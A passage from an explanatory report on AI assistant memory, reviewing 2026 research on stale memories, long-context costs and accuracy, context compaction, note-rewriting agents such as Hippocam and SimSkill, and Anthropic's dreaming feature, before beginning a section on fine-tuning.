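These comparisons mostly cover research systems and developers' tools. They are only indirect evidence about the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers can use stronger models and search methods that outsiders haven't seen.

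### The right memory at the wrong moment

Most benchmark questions ask for a fact outright. In ordinary use, the assistant has to notice that a memory matters, or that it no longer does. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios with changes that the user never announces. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The assistant then faces three kinds of request:

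- a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes they do, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan
- an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as one for this week's commute

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 55.2% overall with the full history in its context window. When a new remark concerned the same subject as the old memory, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false assumption in only 30% of cases. In scenarios like the broken leg, where a change in one thing affects another, the rejection rate fell to 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so assistants may now do better. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own tests of staying current, because a user who has forgotten to mention a change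 may also phrase requests as if nothing had happened.

Retrieval errors explain only part of the failure. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the comparison, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of the cases with a false assumption. Even when it had this information, the model gave the wrong response 99% of the time. LightMem had also usually missed the conflict earlier, when the new remark arrived. It found the old memory in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

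Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype that, whenever it saves a memory, checks which older memories the new one might invalidate. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0% on the test, which the same team designed. The largest gain was in rejecting false assumptions. On ordinary requests, the prototype reached only 32% and 43% in the two kinds of scenario, well below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

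Bao and colleagues found that a different kind of rewriting didn't help. When they let Mem0 add memories but not change or delete them, its LoCoMo score rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. The results are compatible, because LoCoMo contains few of the hidden conflicts that Chao and colleagues wrote, and a careless update can destroy a good memory. Rewriting helps only if the system can tell which memories have become false.

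In other cases the search is the main problem. MEME, another benchmark in Bao and colleagues' study, includes questions about facts that depend on one another, so that changing one alters the rest. Given all the relevant passages in order, the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% of these questions correctly. With plain retrieval it answered 3.7% correctly, and no memory system scored above 9.2%. The model could follow the changes, but the searches rarely returned all the passages it needed.

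An assistant can also recall a current, accurate fact and be wrong to mention it. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring stored details about the user into answers that don't need them. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether they return to the same preference until the user tires of it, or raise something private in the wrong setting. If the bookkeeper once asked about her own medical leave, the assistant shouldn't mention it while she is sharing her screen with a customer. LoCoMo and LongMemEval don't test for these mistakes, so a system could score highest on both and still make them regularly.

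### What would settle the question

Recall would be largely solved if an assistant with a year of history scored nearly as well as it does with perfect memory, on tests that include the selection failures described above. Independent testers would need to check the reference answers and compare the assistant with a strong plain search.

MEME gives a rough idea of how far assistants are from reliable recall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 85.5% overall when given the right passages and 44.7% with the best memory system. If guessing would score zero, that is a memory score of about 0.52 on the scale where perfect memory scores 1. A score above 0.95 on a year-long history, replicated by a second group, would be strong evidence that assistants can recall the right thing at the right time, while another point on LoCoMo would add almost no evidence.

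Hendrycks and colleagues could accept such a result and still say that the model lacks memory, since the record would be stored outside it. Patel's objection would also still apply. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval was stated in the conversation. A system at the top of that ranking can do very badly on a test of whether it understands how a particular person reasons. Patel's editors use that kind of understanding when they judge a clip that nobody has discussed with them.

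MemoryAgentBench's test of learning a task from examples is the part closest to Patel's concern, and no system in Bao and colleagues' comparison scored much above 51% on it. When they broke the history into short facts, their own system's score on this test fell from 47.7% to 15.4%, probably because the model no longer had the worked examples it had been learning from.

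## Can longer context windows take the place of memory?

A search can miss the passage that matters, and a note can leave out the worked example that a model was learning from. An assistant that kept its whole history in the context window would avoid both problems. But today's windows are too small for a year of work, and every extra token takes hardware memory and computation. Models also tend to use a long context less well than a short one, although the newest models have improved a great deal.

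### Why length is expensive

Language models relate the words in a text to one another through attention. In each layer of the network, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. An attention head, one of many units that work side by side in a layer, compares the new token's query **q** with the key **k** of every token so far. It then turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

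*a*ᵢ = exp(**q** · **k**ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. When the bookkeeper's assistant reaches the currency on an invoice, a head can give most of its weight to the remark about euros and almost none to last week's small talk.

For a text of *n* tokens, each attention head makes about *n*²/2 of these comparisons, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many.

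The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software keeps them in a cache and doesn't compute them again. The cache grows with every token. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number. (Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions.) Each token adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

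or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens take about 328 GB.

Suppose an assistant takes in 100 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. That comes to 12 million words a year, or about 16 million tokens, and the cache would need about 5.2 TB. A one-million-token window would hold only the last 16 working days.

Reading all this also costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a price of $10 per million input tokens. The model's window holds one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, but if it could accept 16 million, one reading would cost $160. Follow-up questions may cost less because OpenAI charges separate rates for cached text.

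Developers have several ways to reduce these costs:

- With grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head. The calculation above already assumes this. A model with 64 query heads and no sharing would need a cache eight times as large.
- Quantisation stores each number less precisely. One byte per number instead of two halves the cache.
- Sliding-window attention limits some layers to the most recent few thousand tokens, so only the remaining layers need a full cache.
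- Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons, which mainly saves computing.
- Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a store of fixed size, at the risk of losing older details.

If the illustrative model used one byte per number and sliding windows in three quarters of its layers, the cache for a working year would shrink from 5.2 TB to about 0.65 TB. That is still a lot of fast memory for one user. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that an agent still has to work from the full record even if a long context is processed more efficiently.

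### The advertised window and the usable one

A simplified case suggests why a model may have trouble with a long record. Suppose that one token is relevant, that its score in the formula above is 10 higher than every other token's, and that the others all tie. Its weight is then

*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n* − 1)

which is 96% in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of one million. Real models have many heads and can learn to separate scores more sharply, so this dilution isn't inevitable. But a model that copes well with short texts has not necessarily learned to do so.

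Early tests hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added harder tasks, such as finding several items or combining information from the whole text, to measure how much of the advertised window was usable. NoLiMa, from 2025, removed most of the shared wording between the question and the hidden fact so models couldn't simply match words. For example, a question about which customer is in France might depend on a sentence that mentions only Lyon.

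Some of these tests have become too easy, but others remain difficult. When Huang, Wang and colleagues designed *ATLAS* (2026), they found that the leading models had saturated RULER's combining tasks. But *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on three long-context benchmarks, including a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa, and found that accuracy still fell as the text got longer. On one benchmark, the models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text.

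Companies often report their own results on a test called MRCR v2. The version with eight "needles" hides eight similar items in a long conversation, and the model must find a particular one.

| Model | Score at a shorter length | Score at or near one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported here | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 76% at launch, 78.3% in a later comparison |
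| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000 to one million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000 to one million |

The launch figures for the two older Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, and those for Gemini come from R&D World, which warns that changes to the test make some scores hard to compare. AllThings.How takes the later comparison of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 from Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6 but much worse at using its context window, so a new release doesn't always improve this ability.

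Astra's result is impressive. Willison (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long context, though he describes the company's benchmarks as self-reported. OpenAI left the columns for Claude and Gemini blank. Even so, the scores support Amodei's claim that engineering can reduce the loss of accuracy in long windows. They give less support to his confidence about window size, since Google's models have offered one million tokens since 2024 and Astra's window is no larger.

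Using a long record also takes more than finding an item in it. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on eight abilities, seven of them with texts of 8,000 to one million tokens. Each score is the area under a curve of accuracy against text length, so it summarises all the lengths up to a limit. When they raised the limit from 128,000 to one million tokens, the overall score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. Part of the average loss comes from models with smaller context windows, because the testers had to cut out the middle of texts that didn't fit.

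The losses differed greatly between abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but it scored 98.3 on learning to classify new items from labelled examples in the text. GPT-5.2 scored 98.0 on learning from examples, but its score for answering questions from a large collection of passages fell from 74.9 to 30.5. So a model might learn a firm's invoice categories from a year of examples and still fail to find the one email that settles a dispute. Scores for understanding code fell comparatively little, which fits the view that programming is well suited to long context windows.

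Models can become less accurate when a task requires harder reasoning, even if the text is no longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens and more. Several did well on the basic tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, most models completed more than 70% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of background, but accuracy dropped quickly as the background grew.

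A longer text can also make a model more likely to invent an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all but one were less accurate at the longer length. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of made-up answers about things that weren't in the documents rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

Most of these results predate Astra, which may do much better on these tests too. But a high score for finding eight items doesn't show that a model can work out from 16 days of correspondence why a customer has become difficult.

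*CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at one million. At four and ten million tokens, the collection did not fit in any tested model's context window, so the researchers had to use retrieval or agents that build up a memory as they read.

### What compaction loses

Agents that outgrow their context window usually rely on compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a version that starts when the remaining space falls below a threshold and keeps the last few exchanges in full alongside the summary. *RECAP* (2026) explains that at the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with the work since then. A detail from the first day therefore stays in context only if every successive summary includes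 it.

It is hard to choose when to compact the context. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), waiting until the window is nearly full leaves the model working with a lot of stale text, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and remove information the model still needs. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that a mistake in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone. The model would have to compare the summary with the text it replaced.

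*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one compaction disrupts an agent's work. The researchers collected 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three attempts. They stopped each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of 12 models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models.

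Some of these failures have other causes. The agent was allowed only as many further steps as an earlier successful run had needed, so it had none to spare for recovering lost information and might sometimes have failed even with the full history. The histories were also fairly short, averaging 35,000 tokens for search tasks and 9,000 for programming, so a real agent would not have had to compact most of them.

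On search tasks, success fell from 52.9% when the cut came early to 34.6% when it came late, while on programming tasks it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The agent can reread finished programming work in the files, whereas evidence from a search may exist only in the context. With no history or summary, the agent completed 71.9% of the programming tasks from the three-quarter point when the earlier work was still in the files, and 15.6% when the files were restored to their original state.

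A poor summary can omit information or mislead the agent. When a summary omitted earlier work, the agent often repeated that work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too soon. For example, a summary could change "the Lyon customer may have paid twice" to "the Lyon customer paid twice", and the bookkeeper's assistant would have no reason to check.

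### Three rounds of compaction

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (May 2026), Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues tested repeated compaction. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each and draw 1,146 questions from them. In each round, they reduced the context to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. They then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the original conversation.

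With the full original conversation in its context, the model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. That fell to 43.2% after one round of compaction and 36.8% after three. For comparison, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each project on practice conversations about facts from all four stretches of work. With the adapter and only the question in its context, the model answered 80.4% correctly.

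The questions covered three kinds of memory. "Semantic" here means the user's lasting preferences, such as running tests before calling a job finished. "Procedural" means lessons from mistakes, such as which command to use instead of one that doesn't exist. "Episodic" means facts about the project, such as a database's address.

| What the model had | Semantic (184 questions) | Procedural (154) | Episodic (808) | All |
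|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither context nor training | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Context after three compactions | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Knowledge trained into an adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| The full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Preferences seem to survive compaction best, but the model could guess many of them without any context. On a scale where 0 is the model's score without context and 1 is its score with the full conversation, compaction scored 0.51 on preferences, 0.32 on procedural lessons and 0.29 on project facts. Overall, compaction scored 0.32 and the adapter scored 0.88.

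These results are good evidence that repeated summaries lose details, but weaker evidence about how summarizing compares with training. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, picked out the facts for training, wrote the practice material and judged the answers. The practice material had the same short question-and-answer form as the test. Dennis and colleagues tested only software projects and didn't check whether training had damaged the model's other abilities. They also didn't let the compacted version search the old transcripts, which would probably have recovered many facts.

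The three rounds were also artificial. The original conversation and its three continuations totaled about 240,000 tokens, which would fit easily in a one-million-token window. A current assistant might not have needed to compact them, although *Slipstream* reports that agents often compact their context well before the window is full.

If every round lost the same share of what was left, and three rounds kept 36.8%, each round would keep the cube root of 0.368, or about 72%. Ten rounds would then leave

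0.368^(10/3) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%. The measured loss was far from constant, however. The first round kept 48% of the original score, while the next two kept about 92% each. If the later rate continued, the score after ten rounds would be about 21%. The score also can't fall much below 11.8%, which the model gets without any context.

There are good reasons for the loss to slow down. A summary doesn't shorten everything evenly. If it did, 60,000 tokens of conversation would shrink to 10,000, then 1,667, then 278, which is too few to hold all the facts that the model still got right. The facts that survive one summary are probably those that the next is likely to keep, and later work may mention them again. A program's name comes up every day, but the reason for rejecting a design may not come up again until somebody proposes that design. Loss could speed up, however, if a project kept growing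 while the space for its summary didn't.

Heavier compression can lose as much in a single step. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, shortened them by a factor of about 37, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered eight correctly and said the other 12 were missing. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, and Claude may have known some of the answers from its training. But it made nothing up, so at least when a user asks directly, a missing fact doesn't have to lead to a false answer.

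Developers are looking for ways to avoid repeated summaries. *REMORY* (2026) adds a trained neural memory to the written summary and reports consistent gains with two models. OpenAI introduced a different method for Codex, its programming assistant, alongside Astra. The model keeps notes as it moves from one context window to the next, and can search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. This might preserve both Patel's optimisation and the reason for it, but it relies on notes and retrieval as well as the context window.

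### A test on a year of work

Independent researchers could settle much of this by giving one model a full year's record from a real job and testing it on questions kept private. They would compare four set-ups: the whole record in context, repeated compaction, notes with search, and only the passages needed for each question. The last would show how well the model scores when the right passages are always selected. Some questions should require a single fact, and others a decision based on events months apart.

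A one-million-token window is still too small for the whole-record part of this test, since a working year takes about 16 million tokens. Researchers could start with 16 days and lengthen the record as windows grow. If the model did about as well with everything in context as with only the right passages, and continued to do so up to a year, a long window could replace the recall that people get from long-term memory, and the remaining objection would be the price. If it did much worse with everything in context, Hassabis would be right that better selection matters more than a larger window.

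Patel would still want to know whether the model had become better at the job. To find out, the testers should add new tasks and compare how well the model does them with one month of experience in context and with twelve months.

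## Do assistants get better at a job by rewriting their notes?

An assistant with a complete record of its work could still do the job no better than in its first week. To improve while its weights stay fixed, it has to turn that record into text that helps with new tasks, such as a list of lessons or a small program it can rerun.

### Writing down a lesson

Most systems of this kind repeat four steps. The agent does a task, writes down a lesson, merges it with earlier lessons, and reads the result before the next task. Suppose the Lyon customer disputes several invoices that arrived late in the month. The bookkeeper's assistant writes, "Lyon disputes invoices that arrive in the last week of the month, so send them earlier." The next time it bills Lyon, it reads this note first and sends the invoice on the 15th.

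Researchers were building agents that saved what they learned for later tasks by 2023, according to *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Reflexion turned feedback on a task into written advice for later attempts. Voyager, which played the computer game Minecraft, saved working programs in a growing library of skills.

The hard part is choosing what to write. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The merging step is also risky because it can change lessons that were correct when the agent wrote them.

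### Notes that get worse with use

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this loop on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and everyday apps (AppWorld). They also built a stream of puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In the main experiments, the agents learned from tasks they had already solved or from correct solutions, so mistakes in that material can't explain bad notes.

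The notes typically helped at first and then became less useful. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked at around the 20th update and then fell until the 100th, whatever the size limit on the notes. They sometimes ended lower than the score without notes. In WebShop, an agent with notes from 8 examples succeeded on 64% of 50 new shopping tasks. With notes from 128 examples, it succeeded on 20%, the same as with no notes.

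The most striking result involves 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solves without notes. Zhang and colleagues had it update its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time, and go through the set repeatedly. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of them, or 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from the whole set in one go, it still solved all 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 fails, but the main text and chart show that this is roughly the share it solves.)

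This test used old puzzles, so it doesn't measure skill at new ones. It also makes the notes look slightly worse than they are, because a model may fail some puzzles on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. A larger test, on 33 puzzles with ten runs each, reduces this problem. GPT-5.4's average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. The researchers' choice of puzzles can't explain the drop between the first pass and the tenth.

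Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage their own notes, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete them.

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

They conclude that greater capability moves the peak but does not prevent the decline. But Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without notes. The scores are also noisy. If each comes from 50 puzzles, as in the study's other tests on new puzzles, one puzzle is worth two points. Measuring the decline from the best of several noisy scores also exaggerates it. Even so, all four models dropped at least ten points from their peak, and only one finished above where it started.

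Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems, and each got worse after its peak in at least one setting. Long prompts don't seem to be the cause of the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

### How a good lesson goes bad

Some agents drew a single lesson from cases that had little in common. When a model could choose which puzzles to keep as examples, it took 568 puzzles before it had saved some of each of the six types. When it had to write a general lesson after every eight puzzles, it often merged different types into one lesson.

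Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. At the bookkeeper's firm, the note about Lyon might become "customers dispute invoices that arrive late in the month" and then "send invoices early". The assistant might then bill a customer in Porto before the goods had left the warehouse. In ScienceWorld, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 15 tasks in turn. The agent scored 203 points fewer with notes accumulated over all the tasks than with notes written afresh for each one. A language model classified about five times as many entries as overgeneral in the accumulated notes as in the fresh ones.

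When an agent practised on one narrow family of puzzles, its notes kept working on puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations of them.

A single bad entry in an assistant's notes can make it much worse at a job. One set of WebShop notes contained a routine that led the agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying anything. The agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that routine.

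Frequent rewriting makes these errors more likely to accumulate, because an early lesson has to survive every later update, as a detail does in repeated compaction. Suppose each update has a 98% chance of preserving the detail that a lesson applies only to Lyon. The chance that it survives 50 updates is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the assistant wrote all its lessons in one pass, the chance would still be 98%. Real errors aren't independent like this, but the calculation suggests why one pass over the record can produce better notes than many small updates from the same material.

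This differs from catastrophic interference because the model's weights don't change, and the notes can get worse even while the set of tasks stays the same.

### Keeping the original cases

To find a remedy, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles but limited how it could edit its notes. The table shows its accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the agent could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
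| Rewrite its notes after each puzzle | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original cases and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning edits but allowing deletions recovered more than 20 points. Hiding the earlier notes also helped a lot, presumably because mistakes in them could no longer influence new notes. But no version worked as well as the original cases, so the agent must have lost some useful information the first time it wrote a lesson.

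In another experiment, agents could choose whether to keep cases, delete them or turn them into lessons. They mostly kept cases, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons at every step. Turning off lesson-writing made no difference or helped slightly.

People who think notes and retrieval are enough argue that an assistant should keep examples as well as rules, and these results support that argument. The agents could keep only 50 or 100 cases, so they didn't need an enormous record. With 12 disputes a year, the bookkeeper's firm could keep every disputed invoice for at least four years within the 50-case limit.

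Written lessons can still help, however. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 58% to 85% with lessons from four methods, and 90% with all the original records. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with written lessons, at 74%, against at most 70% with the records. Zhang and colleagues also accept that records can't grow for ever and that agents will eventually need to generalise from them.

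### Hippocam and SimSkill

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that replaces the details in its context with a short account when it finishes part of a task. It condenses these accounts again as they get older, but it expands or corrects the lessons it uses in new work. It keeps the original messages and can open them if the short version isn't enough.

Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with a plain agent and six other memory methods, all using the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After practice, Hippocam completed 97.8% of a set of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.4% for the plain agent. ACE, one of the other methods, also completed 97.8%. On ScienceWorld, ACE averaged 91.9% progress and Hippocam 81.9%.

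The tasks were only partly new. Each ALFWorld task came from a different game file, but some repeated an earlier task's goal and room with the objects moved. In a harder test, agents did science experiments, with their memory from the household tasks restored before each one. Hippocam averaged 78.9% progress, compared with 48.8% for the plain agent. This is good evidence that written experience can help with a different kind of task, although three of the six other methods did worse than using no memory. When Zeng and colleagues moved Hippocam from answering questions to checking factual claims, its advantage over the plain agent was only 2.5 points.

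The developers ran these tests themselves, once per condition, and didn't give every method the same amount of computing. Hippocam also still completed 94.0% of the ALFWorld tasks when Zeng and colleagues replaced its condensed older experience with an empty placeholder. Much of its improvement over the plain agent may therefore come from recent experience and the way it organises its current work, rather than from its store of lessons.

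Across 300 tasks in two other fields, medical diagnosis and choosing software tools, Hippocam showed no sign of the decline that Zhang and colleagues found. Its cumulative accuracy on diagnosis rose from 87.3% after 150 tasks to 93.0% after 300, so it got about 98.7% of the last 150 right. However, the researchers stopped testing the plain agent at 150 tasks, so some of the rise may have come from easier cases.

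SimSkill learns to use SUMO, a road traffic simulator. It sets itself tasks, attempts them, has a separate critic check the results, and saves what it learned as instructions, working scripts and pages of facts. In about 80 hours it built up 150 skills and 153 pages.

The critic and the simulator help SimSkill catch bad lessons. At one point the agent concluded that SUMO couldn't represent a limited fleet of shared bicycles. The critic rejected this and two later explanations, so SimSkill saved a page about what SUMO can do instead of a false rule. In another case, the agent repaired an old script that failed when it was reused.

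Liu and colleagues froze this library and tested three models on two sets of 40 new tasks, both with SimSkill and in plain Claude Code. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Model | Standard set: plain | Standard set: SimSkill | Hard set: plain | Hard set: SimSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 23 | 0 | 2 |

A third model, GLM-5.2, completed one task fewer with SimSkill on the standard set and the same number on the hard set.

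SimSkill's critic and procedures could help even without memory, so the fairest comparison is with the same system using an empty library. Liu and colleagues ran that comparison only on the standard set of 40 tasks, where the library raised DeepSeek's total from 34 to 38 and Qwen's from 16 to 23. Those are gains of 10 and 17.5 percentage points, but with so few tasks, chance would typically shift such differences by about 7 points for DeepSeek and 11 for Qwen.

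The tasks were new, but a different model from those being tested, Claude Opus 5, did most of the practice and wrote most of the library. The results show that DeepSeek and Qwen can benefit from another model's notes, but they don't show that either model improved through its own practice. Opus 5 also judged whether each task had succeeded, although GLM-5.2, acting as a second judge on the hard set, gave SimSkill higher average scores too.

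### Training a better note-taker

If models write poor lessons because nobody has trained them to write good ones, training might help. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed rewarding a model for notes that help on later tasks. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Auto-Dreamer*. They trained a separate model to consolidate an agent's notes, without training the agent itself.

The consolidator reads a group of notes, checks the original records where necessary, and writes a smaller set to replace them. Its reward for a new set of notes *S* is

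*r* = *U*(*S*) + α[*U*(*S*) − *U*(*S* with some notes hidden)]

Here *U* is the agent's average score on practice tasks, α is a positive weight on the second part, and the last term is an average over random choices of which notes to hide. If two notes contain the same lesson, hiding one doesn't lower the agent's score, so duplicates earn no extra reward. If a note misleads the agent, hiding it raises the score, so the consolidator loses reward.

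Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld. In a test where notes built up over time, the agent succeeded on 41.1% of ScienceWorld tasks, seven percentage points more than with the best alternative, and used a twelfth as much memory. The consolidator also beat the alternatives in two environments it hadn't trained on, ALFWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. This suggests that training can prevent at least some bad rewriting. However, the result comes from the consolidator's own developers, and the agent still failed more than half the ScienceWorld tasks, so many of its notes may still be bad.

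### Harvey's sixfold rise

Anthropic's dreaming feature, which reviews past sessions and reorganises an agent's notes between them, is the best-known commercial version of this idea. Anthropic says in its launch announcement that completion rates at Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, the number of tasks, or whether the later tasks were new.

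The sixfold rise in the completion rate of Harvey's agents is hard to interpret without the starting rate, which must have been 16.7% or lower because completion can't exceed 100%. A rise from 1% to 6% would leave 94 failures in every 100 tasks, while a rise from 16% to 96% would leave four. In a test of 50 tasks, going from one success to six would be a sixfold rise.

A low starting rate is plausible for legal work. In November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a test of legal work with documents and spreadsheets, passed 27.08% of tasks. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Harvey improved its agents by analysing their failures. The average score on 12 tasks slightly more than doubled, from 40.8% to 87.7%. Five of those tasks had started at 2% to 7%, so a company that reported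 only one of the five could have claimed a much larger multiple.

The kind of lesson matters too. Anthropic mentions workarounds for file types and patterns in using particular tools. If an agent fails every task involving a certain file type, one note about how to open it could greatly raise the completion rate. That is useful, but it is more like the bookkeeper learning a password than learning which customers will cause trouble.

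Nobody appears to have published an independent test of dreaming on new tasks. *Dreaming Curates Memories to Eliminate Agent Drift*, an unsigned summary, reports 5.4 times as many completions on 18 programming tasks after dreaming. But the agent repeated the same tasks, so it could have benefited from remembering the solutions. Whole numbers of completed tasks out of 18 can't give a ratio of 5.4, so the figure must include partial credit or repeated runs, which the summary doesn't explain.

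*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticizes dreaming for not checking whether the new notes help with future requests. It bases this criticism on a description of the product and doesn't test the two systems against each other. It also says dreaming's deletions are permanent, but The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that the process creates a new memory store and leaves the original intact.

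Keeping the original should limit the damage from a bad rewrite. But according to The Decoder, dreaming can read at most 100 past sessions at a time. If the bookkeeper's firm ran ten sessions a day, that would cover ten working days. Unless someone selected older sessions, earlier lessons would survive only in the notes, and each rewrite could distort them a little more.

### Testing whether notes become skill

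A convincing experiment would follow one unchanged model through a year of real work, such as handling disputed invoices for several firms. Researchers would run four versions of the assistant with the same computing budget:

- one with no memory
- one that can search the original cases but writes no lessons
- one that rewrites its notes after every task
- one that consolidates its notes once a month and keeps the original cases

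Each month, the researchers would freeze the memory and give every version the same new set of 400 private tasks. With 400 tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between two versions by no more than about 3.5 points. Some tasks should resemble earlier ones, others should combine familiar problems in new ways, and others should look familiar but need a different solution. People new to the job should do a smaller set of tasks, using notebooks, so that the researchers can calculate the skill-gain ratio. Independent graders should check the work without knowing which version produced it.

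The most important comparison is with an assistant that searches the original cases, which may do well by finding a similar dispute and copying the solution. If the version with monthly notes does better on new combinations, its notes must contain something useful that the model couldn't get from the cases alone. Its advantage should also grow as the record outgrows the context window. If the advantage lasted the whole year and the assistant improved about as much as the newcomers, it would be hard to deny that it had gained skill from its notes. If searching the cases worked just as well, the firm wouldn't need to pay for rewriting the notes.

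## Can experience be written into the model's weights?

An assistant that learns through notes has to reread them every session, and it can't use a lesson it never wrote down or fails to find. Training the model on its experience could avoid both problems. The bookkeeper's assistant would tend to bill Lyon early even with nothing about Lyon in its context window. The difficulty is changing the weights enough to store new experience without damaging what they already store.

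### Fine-tuning on past sessions

The most direct method continues the kind of training that produced the model. Software turns past sessions into training examples, and the model predicts each next token. The loss for a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "euros" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At 0.9, it is about 0.1. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss *L*:

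θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇*L* measures how the loss changes with each weight. After enough steps, the model writes "euros" without having the bookkeeper's remark in its context.

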